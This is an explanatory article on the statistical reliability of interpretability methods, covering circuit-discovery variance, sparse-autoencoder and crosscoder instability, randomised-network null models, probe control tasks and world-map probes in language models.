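Removing the direction flipped nearly a fifth of the answers, although the paper's title suggests that the direction was readable but had no effect. The narrower finding is that the features most aligned with a direction needn't be the ones that give it its effect, partly because alignment ignores how active a feature is. The paper's most striking comparison is 27% against 6%, but the 27% came from removing 54 features. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the data and tested removals on the other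 half, removing features high on both lists flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing an equal number high only on the alignment list flipped 8.5%.

It is also unclear what the flips mean. In one test on 800 statements, 86 of the model's 710 "True" answers became "False", while only 4 of its 90 "False" answers became "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features clearly affect how readily this model says "True", but this doesn't show that the model uses them to work out whether a statement is true. A failed intervention can also be ambiguous. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that other pathways in the network may compensate for what the researcher removed.

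### Scoring the components of a circuit

Interventions are also the usual way to find circuits. A researcher starts with a pair of inputs, such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table", and measures the model's preference for singular verbs over plural ones. The researcher then runs the model on the first input but gives one connection the activation it had on the second:

score = preference with the replacement − normal preference

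If the preference drops from 0.7 to 0.4, the connection's score is −0.3. Some researchers instead remove a connection's information by substituting an average activation. They average each connection's scores over many pairs and keep those with the largest averages, ignoring the sign.

Exact scoring takes two runs for each connection and pair, or about 65 million runs for GPT-2's roughly 32,500 connections and 1,000 pairs. Researchers therefore often estimate the scores with edge attribution patching, which multiplies the change in a connection's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a small change in that activation. This assumes the rate stays the same for larger changes, so the estimate can be badly wrong where the rate varies.

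### How much discovered circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much scores varied between inputs on three standard language tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Even exact scores had a standard deviation of about half the mean in GPT-2. With the approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

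They then repeated the whole search on changed data, for example on 100 resampled versions of the same dataset. They compared circuits by their Jaccard index, which is the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in at least one. Circuit error is the fraction of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different outputs.

| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
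|---|---|---|
| Resampled examples | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets from the same source | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits with 20 connections each and an index of 0.561 would share about 14 of them. Méloux and colleagues interpret the table as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable under changes of wording than under sampling noise. This interpretation is hard to accept as it stands, because a new dataset contains sampling noise too. The rows also aren't fully comparable, because the paraphrasing test covered only two of the three tasks.

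The choice of settings mattered even more. On a task about choosing a later year, they found circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with seven combinations of scoring rule, averaging rule and replacement. Six of the seven circuits had a circuit error of 19% or 20%, but their Jaccard index with the median circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1. The lowest index came from a circuit with 10 connections, which shared 3 of them with a median circuit of 28. Part of the low score is due to size, since a 10-connection circuit entirely inside the median circuit would still score only 0.36.

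The other two tasks are weaker evidence of instability, because all seven circuits for each task disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs. There is little reason to expect such poor explanations to agree with each other. Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, though they stress that the threshold is tentative. A researcher should report the circuit error alongside the index, because a search that always returned the same useless circuit would also count as stable.

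*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) suggests that a better scoring rule can fix part of the problem. The standard improvement on edge attribution patching changes the input in small steps and averages the gradients. The paper's version weights each gradient by how much the activation changed during that step. On samples of 1,000 examples, its circuits overlapped at least as much as the standard method's, with comparable accuracy.

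Different wordings are harder to deal with. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates for one grammar task fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between groups. The index of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts can be compatible with this result, because Méloux and colleagues averaged the scores over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit, and they didn't paraphrase this task. An average over several templates can be stable even if the model handles each template differently, so a stable circuit isn't necessarily one that the model uses for any particular prompt.

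Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as |1 − circuit's effect / full model's effect|, where the effect is the change in preference between the two inputs. They also explain that some single prompts get alarming scores because the full model's effect is small. If the model's effect is 0.8 and the circuit's is 0.6, unfaithfulness is 0.25. If the effects are 0.01 and 0.21, they still differ by 0.2, but unfaithfulness is 20. A researcher who sees a huge value should check the difference between the two effects before concluding that the circuit has failed.

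### When a different direction is good enough

A detector, like any explanation judged by its usefulness, doesn't have to be unique. Someone who wants to flag deceptive replies could use either of two directions that classify equally well, even if they differ as much as those in the resampling example and the model uses neither. The detector does have to be accurate on the kinds of replies it will be used on, including honest role-play and lies in unfamiliar formats.

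High accuracy isn't enough to support the claim that a model "computes truth along this direction". The direction should also stay roughly the same across fitting rules and samples, and changing it should alter the model's answers in the expected way on statements where truth doesn't coincide with the features that usually accompany it. Using a circuit to control a model also requires more evidence than a good score on the original prompts. In one case, Wu and colleagues used a circuit found on one sentence to try to encourage plural verbs in another, and the model became more likely to choose singular ones.

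## Refitting learned dictionaries of features

Tiwari and colleagues split up a truth direction using a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. That dictionary was itself fitted to activations, and another fit to the same activations might have given different features. A shortage of data wouldn't explain the difference, because a sparse autoencoder needs no labels and researchers can train it on billions of tokens (words or word fragments). The evidence so far from dictionaries is that abundant data doesn't remove the dependence on the inference method.

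### What the training rewards

A sparse autoencoder turns one layer's activations, h, into a list of feature strengths, z, most of them zero. It then turns the strengths back into an approximation of the activations, ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ removes negative strengths, and each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the activations. Training adjusts the weights W and b to minimise the average of

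‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (sparsity penalty)

In the L1 version, the penalty is the sum of the strengths. The TopK version instead keeps the k largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero.

Many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. Suppose part of the activations' variation lies in a plane. Three directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct any point in the plane, using at most two of them at a time. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives another set that can do the same, though each new direction is 60 degrees from the nearest old one. If a TopK autoencoder can use two of its k active features for this plane, both sets give the same reconstruction error.

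The L1 penalty can sometimes distinguish the old set of features from the rotated set. Representing a point one unit along an old direction takes a total strength of 1 with the old set and 2 with the rotated set, which needs two features at strength 1 each. If the activations cluster along the three old directions, L1 favours the old set. TopK does too if it has room for only one more active feature.

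### How many features two runs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Because a dictionary's features come in no particular order, they matched features across dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions, which detect features, and once on the decoder directions, which reconstruct the activations. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both runs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

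Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. The similarities formed two distinct peaks, so the result doesn't depend much on the choice of 0.7 as the threshold for a match. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries for Pythia. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

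They attribute this to the training objective, which has many local optima (solutions that no small adjustment improves). Overlap fell when they used larger dictionaries or a larger k, and rose with longer training. The 30% figure is therefore specific to one setup.

A feature can have a convincing description and still not recur in another run. One Pythia feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The feature's partner in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.10 and responded to fragments of words.

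### Stable features and divided subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. For each feature, they calculated the fraction of the other 95 runs that contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. This fraction averaged about 75%, much higher than the overlap for Pythia and Llama, but the matching rule did not use encoder directions, and the model and layer were different. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

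These dictionaries had trained on 1 billion tokens. With longer training, the unstable share levelled off near 8%, even at 10 billion.

To compare how useful stable and unstable features are, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of each from the reconstruction. They removed four times as many unstable features, because those are active less often. Removing stable features still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when it ran on the reconstructed activations. Among features with good descriptions, the description mentioned a substring, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. Stable features more often responded to phrases and grammatical constructions.

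An unstable feature can still reflect something real. If several concepts vary within one plane, each run may divide the plane differently, as in the example with three directions. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on synthetic activations with 32 dimensions and 100 true features. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight randomly chosen features.

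They then trained TopK autoencoders with several seeds. The 80 generic features reappeared in nearly every run and closely matched the true ones. The 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true ones poorly. But the subspaces the runs learned for these 20 overlapped much more than random subspaces would. The runs had mostly divided the same plane in different ways, but someone who looked only for matching features would have concluded that they had found different things there.

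This shows that the explanation is possible, but GPT-2 is a less clear case. Its unstable features had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, out of 768. The main directions of one run's unstable features captured other runs' unstable features well, but a random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of an average direction's squared length. There is better evidence from a linear classifier, which was trained to recognise unstable features in one run and recognised them about equally well in another. Unstable features therefore seem to occupy a characteristic region, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains all of them.

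Changing the objective had a large effect on stability:

| Objective | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

TopK became less stable as k rose, as the plane example suggests. JumpReLU explained as much variance as TopK with a third as many unstable features. L1 was by far the most stable, but it explained less variance at a similar number of active features. Stability alone is not a good reason to choose L1, because a penalty can push every run towards the same wrong answer.

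### Features that look unique to a chat model

A crosscoder is a dictionary trained jointly on two models. Researchers use it to find what changes when a developer turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. Each feature has one strength shared by both models and a separate direction in each. If its direction in the base model has a length near zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

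Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders with 73,728 features on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Their L1 version found 3,176 chat-only features. The L1 penalty for a feature with strength f is

f × (length of base direction + length of chat direction)

and this can make a shared feature look chat-only in two ways.

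The first is shrinkage. In an invented example, a feature with a strength of 1 should contribute 1 unit to the chat activations and 0.3 to the base activations. Reconstruction error is squared, and the penalty is 0.8 per unit of length. Giving the base direction its correct length of 0.3 adds 0.24 in penalty, while leaving it out adds only 0.3² = 0.09 in error. The best length is zero. The chat direction shrinks only to 0.6, so the feature appears to be absent from the base model.

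The other is decoupling. Suppose a concept is equally active in both models, with a strength of 1 and directions of length 1. One shared feature has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. The crosscoder could instead use one chat-only feature and one base-only feature, whose penalties of 1 × (0 + 1) and 1 × (1 + 0) also total 2. The reconstruction is identical too, so the L1 penalty does not favor the shared feature.

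Minder and colleagues checked for both problems by asking how much of each chat-only feature was really present in the base model. They found the multiplier β that best fits the feature's chat contribution to a target y, by minimising

sum over inputs of ‖β × strength × chat direction − y‖²

They did this for both models and divided the base β by the chat β. For the error ratio, y is the part of the activations that the other features fail to reconstruct. A high error ratio suggests shrinkage, because the crosscoder has left the feature's contribution in the base model's error. For the reconstruction ratio, y is the reconstruction. A high reconstruction ratio suggests decoupling, because other features are reconstructing the same information in the base model. The error ratio in the shrinkage example is 0.3 / 1 = 0.3, and the reconstruction ratio in the decoupling example is 1.

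By this test, with a cut-off of 0.6, 2,132 of the 3,176 chat-only features (67%) were false. The share depends on the cut-off, and only 13 features had both ratios below 0.2. Some of the decoupling may also reflect a real difference. Of the 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features with nearly the same direction, 60% were mostly active in different contexts.

They then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits the number of active features across a batch of inputs instead of penalising length. A shared feature counts once toward this limit, while a decoupled pair counts twice. Under the original definition, this crosscoder had only 134 chat-only features, one of which was false.

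To compare equal numbers of features, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK features whose chat directions were longest relative to their base directions. More of these passed than L1 features at every cut-off. The published counts are 301 BatchTopK features against 13 L1 features at a cut-off of 0.2, and 979 against 201 at 0.4. The comparison may not be perfectly matched, because the BatchTopK count at 0.8 is 3,269, more than the 3,176 features selected.

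An intervention gave stronger evidence. Running the chat model's later layers on the base model's activations changed the chat model's predictions. Correcting those activations with all of either crosscoder's features removed 59% of the change over full replies, so the two crosscoders captured the difference between the models equally well. The researchers then made the correction with only half of the 3,176 features at a time. With BatchTopK, the half that looked most chat-specific removed 50% of the change over the start of each reply, and the other half removed 6%. With L1, the half that looked most chat-specific did no better than the other.

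So two dictionaries with the same overall performance gave 3,176 and 134 chat-only features. The 134 could be too few, because BatchTopK has a bias of its own. It favours a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over a chat-only feature that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by choosing the active features separately for each model. They got more chat-only features, but also more decoupling, and the number of features that passed the test did not increase.

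### The token where a researcher measures the effect

Dictionaries can also appear to disagree because researchers measure them at different tokens. To test whether a feature matters, researchers typically remove its contribution at one token, usually the one where the feature is most active, and record how much the model's next-token predictions change. That token depends on the dictionary, so a researcher comparing two dictionaries may measure the same feature in different sentences.

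Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained six dictionaries from the same starting weights, so that each numbered feature began as the same direction in all six. The dictionaries differed in training choices such as the learning rate and the order of the data. On average, any given pair of dictionaries had the same most active token for 13.9% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% in Gemma-3-1B.

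Noël then calculated how much of the variation in measured effects came from dictionaries disagreeing about particular features:

| Where the effect is measured | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Each dictionary's own most active tokens | 7.6% | 11.9% |
| The same tokens for every dictionary | 0.0% | 2.4% |

Most of the apparent disagreement therefore came from the tokens. Noël had earlier concluded that causal importance isn't a property of a feature, but retracted the claim after making this comparison. The result for Gemma-3-1B is less secure, because a different rule for choosing common tokens left 6.3% instead of 2.4%. The comparison also covers only features active at a common token in all six dictionaries, which excludes many of those that depend most on position.

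These were small dictionaries, trained on 12 million tokens each, but Noël found the same problem in Gemma Scope, a set of dictionaries that Google trained at full scale. Pairs of Gemma Scope dictionaries agreed on the most active token for 30% to 48% of matched features. Even among features with nearly identical directions, agreement reached only about 60%.

Agreement between the six dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B fell from 18.1% to 10.0% as the evaluation text grew sixteenfold, presumably because there were more tokens on which they could disagree. Using the same tokens for every dictionary makes the comparison fair, but the size of the effect still depends on which tokens are used. In one analysis, differences between tokens accounted for 67% of the variation, so a researcher should measure each feature at several tokens.

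The size of the intervention matters too, because removing a strongly active feature changes the activations more than removing a weak one. In one comparison, Noël found that rare features in a trained dictionary had about 0.7 times the effect of similar features in an untrained one. Dividing each effect by the size of the change in activations raised the ratio to 1.7.

### Refitting a dictionary before making a claim

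A researcher who wants to report that a model has a certain feature can do the following:

1. Train several dictionaries with different seeds, and vary the order and sample of the text as well.
2. Train more with a second objective that has a different bias, such as L1 alongside BatchTopK, and check that the reconstructions are of similar quality.
3. Match individual features across runs, and report the overlap at more than one cosine threshold.
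4. For features with no match, compare the subspaces they span, using random subspaces of the same dimension as a baseline.
5. Measure effects at several tokens that are the same for every dictionary.
6. Claim an individual feature only if it recurs, and claim only a subspace if that is all that recurs.

A few seeds are enough to detect serious instability, but not to measure it precisely. A feature that reappears in half of all runs has about a 6% chance of appearing in all four further runs. In a dictionary of thousands of features, hundreds of unstable ones like this could look stable.

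Features that appear in only one run don't support a claim such as "the model has 3,176 concepts that its base version lacks", and a feature's absence from one run doesn't show that the model lacks a concept.

Recurrence across runs is also weak evidence when the runs share something that could produce the recurring result. One group used Gemma Scope to match features between neighbouring layers, but Paulo and Belrose learned that every Gemma Scope dictionary had started from the same seed, which probably helped the features match. Using different seeds wouldn't have exposed the crosscoder problem, because every L1 run has the same penalty. Minder and colleagues found signs of both shrinkage and decoupling in an L1 crosscoder that another group had trained independently.

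Refitting with a second objective can expose the bias of a particular penalty, but all the objectives here assume that activations are sums of a few directions. If a model represented the months as points around a circle, L1 and BatchTopK might both split the circle into similar segments. Those segments would recur across seeds and objectives even though the model had no separate feature for any of them.

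## Running the method where the feature is absent

Refitting can't expose an error that every fit shares, but a researcher can sometimes catch one by running the whole method on a null model, a system built to lack the feature in question. If the method finds the feature there too, finding it in the real model is weak evidence that the model has it.

The best-known demonstration is a 2009 scan of a dead salmon, whose brain appeared to respond to photographs of people. A standard analysis at the time tested many small regions of the brain separately and did not correct for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 false positives.

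### A BERT that had learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on BERT, a 2018 language model, with all its trained weights replaced by random numbers. The paper runs 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the randomised network and tests in two ways whether its activations distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. Some correlations between sentiment and each layer's principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, had p < 0.05. A simple classifier trained on each layer's activations also predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance.

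The correlations would probably disappear after a correction for the number of tests. The classifier's accuracy is a harder problem because it probably isn't due to chance. Random layers scramble the words of a sentence without erasing them, so a review containing "awful" still produces different activations from one containing "wonderful", and the classifier can learn that difference itself. A researcher who compares its accuracy with random guessing will therefore credit the network with information that was already in the text.

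### The test step by step

The paper's remedy is to compare the real network with randomised ones:

1. Choose a number that measures how well the explanation fits, such as a linear probe's accuracy on held-out examples.
2. Calculate it for the real model.
3. Build B null models, for instance by drawing new random weights B times.
4. Run the complete method on each null model, including any search for the best layer or penalty, and calculate the same number.
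5. Calculate p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1).

If the real model were just another draw from the null models, its result would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 results, so it would come first with probability 1 / (B + 1). Without the added 1s, a researcher whose model beat all 20 null models would report p = 0, although luck alone would put the model first one time in 21.

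With B = 20 null models, the smallest attainable p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one null result matches or beats the real one, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. So 20 null models are enough only if the real result beats all of them. With B = 100, the smallest p is about 0.0099, and p stays below 0.05 even if four null results match or beat the real one.

Researchers often report only the best of several layers, and the test has to allow for that. Testing each of BERT's 12 layers separately with a Bonferroni correction requires p to be at most 0.05/12 ≈ 0.0042, which takes at least 239 null models. Researchers can use fewer null models if the number in step 1 is the best layer's accuracy, with the best layer chosen separately for each null model too. They then need only one test.

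### How much the apparent effects shrink

The paper applied this test, with B = 100, to three results from linear probes. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin on 1,000 sentences, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised networks. BERT may still represent sentiment, since its advantage over the randomised networks grew in later layers and a larger test might have found it statistically significant.

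For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the randomised networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat always guessing the most common tag. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Many words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs, so a classifier that can identify the word can usually predict its part of speech.

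The last result came from predicting the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The score was R², the share of the variation the predictions explain, where 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The null models for this test kept Pythia's trained embeddings, the vectors it stores for individual tokens, and randomised the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the gap was about 25 standard deviations.

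That figure measures how reliable the gap is, not how large it is. If the R² of the randomised networks varied with a standard deviation of 0.004, a gain of only 0.1 would be 25 standard deviations. Random layers are also a weak baseline here because they destroy some of the information they receive. The embeddings' score of 0.45 is a better baseline for judging what the trained layers add.

### What each null model rules out

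| Null model | What it keeps | What a researcher can reject if the real model clearly does better |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Architecture and input text | The result needs no training |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Also what the model learned about single tokens | The embeddings already explain the result |
| One reset layer | All other training | That layer's training makes no difference |
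| Rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | The result doesn't depend on individual neurons |
| Shuffled labels | Activations and label frequencies | The method finds a pattern in any labels |

Some of these nulls are useless for some claims. A random rotation Q, for example, doesn't change how accurately a linear probe can predict a concept from the activations. If a probe has weights w on the original activations x, the weights Qw give the same predictions on the rotated activations Qx, because Qw · Qx = w · x. The sum of squared weights is also the same, so ridge and logistic regression will find equally accurate probes. Every null result then equals the observed one, and p is always 1. Rotation is a good null for the claim that a particular neuron responds to a concept, because it mixes all the neurons together.

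Training classifiers on shuffled labels checks for overfitting and for mistakes such as test examples leaking into the training data. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applies this check to models trained to process sequences. On a bracket-matching task, classifiers trained on shuffled labels averaged between 24.15% and 24.32% accuracy, close to the 24.23% that knowing only the position in the sequence would give, while classifiers trained on the real labels reached 100%. This convincingly rules out overfitting, but a randomised network whose input contained the answer would pass the same check.

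How the researcher shuffles labels also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains classifiers to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a classifier could beat an ordinary shuffle by detecting position alone. The paper therefore also shuffles labels only among activations from the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 of its main classifiers beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

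### Control tasks

An earlier technique gives the classifier random labels that it can learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A classifier can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones:

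| Classifier | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear classifier gains a tenth of a point on the real task, but it can memorise almost any assignment of tags to words. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear classifiers were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the word is easier to identify from the first.

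*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks don't resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag in every sentence, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where the control gives a misleading result. Its method, which reads out parts of speech by prompting the model, reached 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. It ranked worst of the methods tested by selectivity, but had looked the best when randomly initialised models were the baseline. The paper explains that accuracy on random tags doesn't measure the classifier alone, because the representation may also supply information that helps with the control task. Selectivity is probably more useful for choosing between classifiers than for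 deciding whether a model has a feature.

### Interpretable features from random networks

Some of the apparent success of sparse autoencoders doesn't require a trained language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of those models. Another language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then used that description to judge whether the feature was active on marked words. A high score means the description predicts the feature's activity well.

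In many settings, especially with the larger models, trained and randomised networks had similar scores. The scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues replaced the input embeddings with fresh random noise at every token, so the scoring did measure something. But a randomised network still gives the same word the same embedding each time, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe.

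Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the randomised models, features stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens. The description scores missed this difference, which a simple count of tokens could detect. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average description score isn't enough to show that sparse autoencoders learn something from trained models, but they don't conclude that the autoencoders learn nothing.

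Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised part of the dictionary instead. One version kept the decoder directions fixed at random values. Another did the same with the encoder directions. A third let the decoder directions move, but only while their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or higher. The restricted dictionaries came close to fully trained ones:

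| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is less random than it sounds, because a direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still have 0.6 to a feature it has learned (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). With thousands of activations, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so 0.6 would be a strong resemblance. The versions with completely fixed directions are cleaner nulls, although the other half of the dictionary still learns from the data. The comparison is good evidence that these four scores can't be used to certify a dictionary, but weaker evidence that trained dictionaries contain only noise.

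### World maps from word vectors

A null model doesn't have to be random. It can also be a simple system that nobody would credit with the claimed ability.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran place names through Llama 2 models and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They then used ridge regression to predict latitude and longitude from these activations, which produced a world map. The land-or-water map, by contrast, came from a model's answers. Gurnee and Tegmark described such spatial representations in activations as "the basic ingredients of a world model".

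*There is a globe in your LLM* used the same set of places with Llama 3, and the globe's predictions were off by 535 miles on average. It excluded about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model couldn't name their country, which probably made the globe look better. A reader suspected that much simpler models would produce something similar, because the names of nearby places tend to occur together in text.

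Earlier research supports the suspicion. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) compared its predictions with those of classifiers and regressions trained on shuffled targets. Beating that baseline shows only that the activations contain some geographical information. Static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which other words each word tends to appear near, contain some too. In the same study, three small language models predicted city coordinates no better than static vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark thought this evidence limited because it covered only a few hundred cities and no large models.

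Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, therefore reran the analysis on their own data, which included 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' static vectors, so no network processed the name as a whole. These averages gave an R² of 0.50–0.59 for coordinates, compared with 0.88–0.91 for Llama 2, and 0.42–0.57 for year of death, compared with 0.79–0.84. They therefore reached more than half of Llama 2's score without a language model, though Llama 2 was clearly better.

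Some of that advantage comes from knowing which place or person a name refers to. An average of word vectors can't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Barenholtz also tried vectors that belong to individual Wikipedia articles. Here are the results for names that have such a vector:

| Representation | Coordinates, R² | Median error | Year of death, R² | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
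| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

As Barenholtz says, the article vectors match Pythia on coordinates by R², but their median error is twice as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few errors of thousands of kilometres can outweigh many good predictions. Pythia probably places most names much more accurately than the article vectors do, and a minority very badly.

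### Where the map's layout comes from

A high R² may show little more than that a model knows which country each place is in. Guessing the average coordinates of the places in each country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama 2's.

A model's activations could contain a separate direction for every country but no information about which countries are neighbours. A linear probe could still learn to convert the France direction into France's coordinates and the Japan direction into Japan's, because the researcher supplies those coordinates during training. On new places in the same countries, the probe would produce a recognisable world map, but the arrangement of the continents would be entirely an artefact of the training labels.

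To test for this, Barenholtz held out one continent at a time. Probes on every representation then predicted the held-out coordinates worse than the average of those coordinates would have. For Llama 2, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. The test is harsh because a linear probe trained without the Americas has to extrapolate to longitudes far outside its training data. The failure removes much of the support that the random split seemed to provide for a map in Llama 2, though it doesn't prove that the model lacks one.

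Other results in the paper are more favourable to Llama 2. At first, the predictions from its activations correlated only weakly with the true coordinates within countries, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Barenholtz then removed everything in the activations that could be predicted linearly from the country and refitted the linear probe. The correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53, presumably because the original probe had mainly fitted the much larger differences between countries. Also removing what could be predicted from static word vectors lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama 2's activations contain a fair amount of local geography that a linear formula can't recover from those word vectors.

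Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word vectors contain maps at all. They assume that two related words i and j occur together with probability

P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

where the distance is in time or space and C is the same function for every pair. For months, this means that the rate depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that word vectors learned from such text vary as sines and cosines of position. The main pair, cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12) for month m, puts the months on a circle. For years and places, a linear probe can combine the waves to recover dates and coordinates.

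They also deleted every sentence that mentioned two months and still found the circle, because many other words depend on the time of year and carry the same information. Similar shapes appear inside large language models. The contrast between a world model and word statistics is therefore less sharp than it seems, since the statistics of what people write about the world reflect its layout. A map in the activations is still weak evidence that the model uses it to reason about geography.

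### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz applied the same baseline to two claims about internal states. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), Tagliabue, Dung and Berg reported a direction in the activations of 25 language models that separates descriptions of pain from fear, other negative emotions, harmless sensations and neutral events. On held-out sentences from their main set, the language models had an AUROC of 0.91–1.00, compared with 0.85–0.88 for static word vectors and 0.73 for counting keywords.

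The static vectors were much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences (AUROC 0.66–0.71), which all 25 language models could do. So vocabulary can mostly account for the main result, but the comparison with positive experiences is better evidence that the language models have something averaged word vectors lack. The language models' scores may be slightly inflated because they came from the best of many layers.

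The emotion claim comes from Sofroniew and colleagues, who found emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using stories whose writer wasn't allowed to name the emotion or use direct synonyms. The original stories weren't available, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that another model had written under the same rule, covering 12 emotions. On new topics, static vectors identified the right emotion 41–51% of the time, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common one. Directions made only from the vectors for the emotions' names did so 28–33% of the time.

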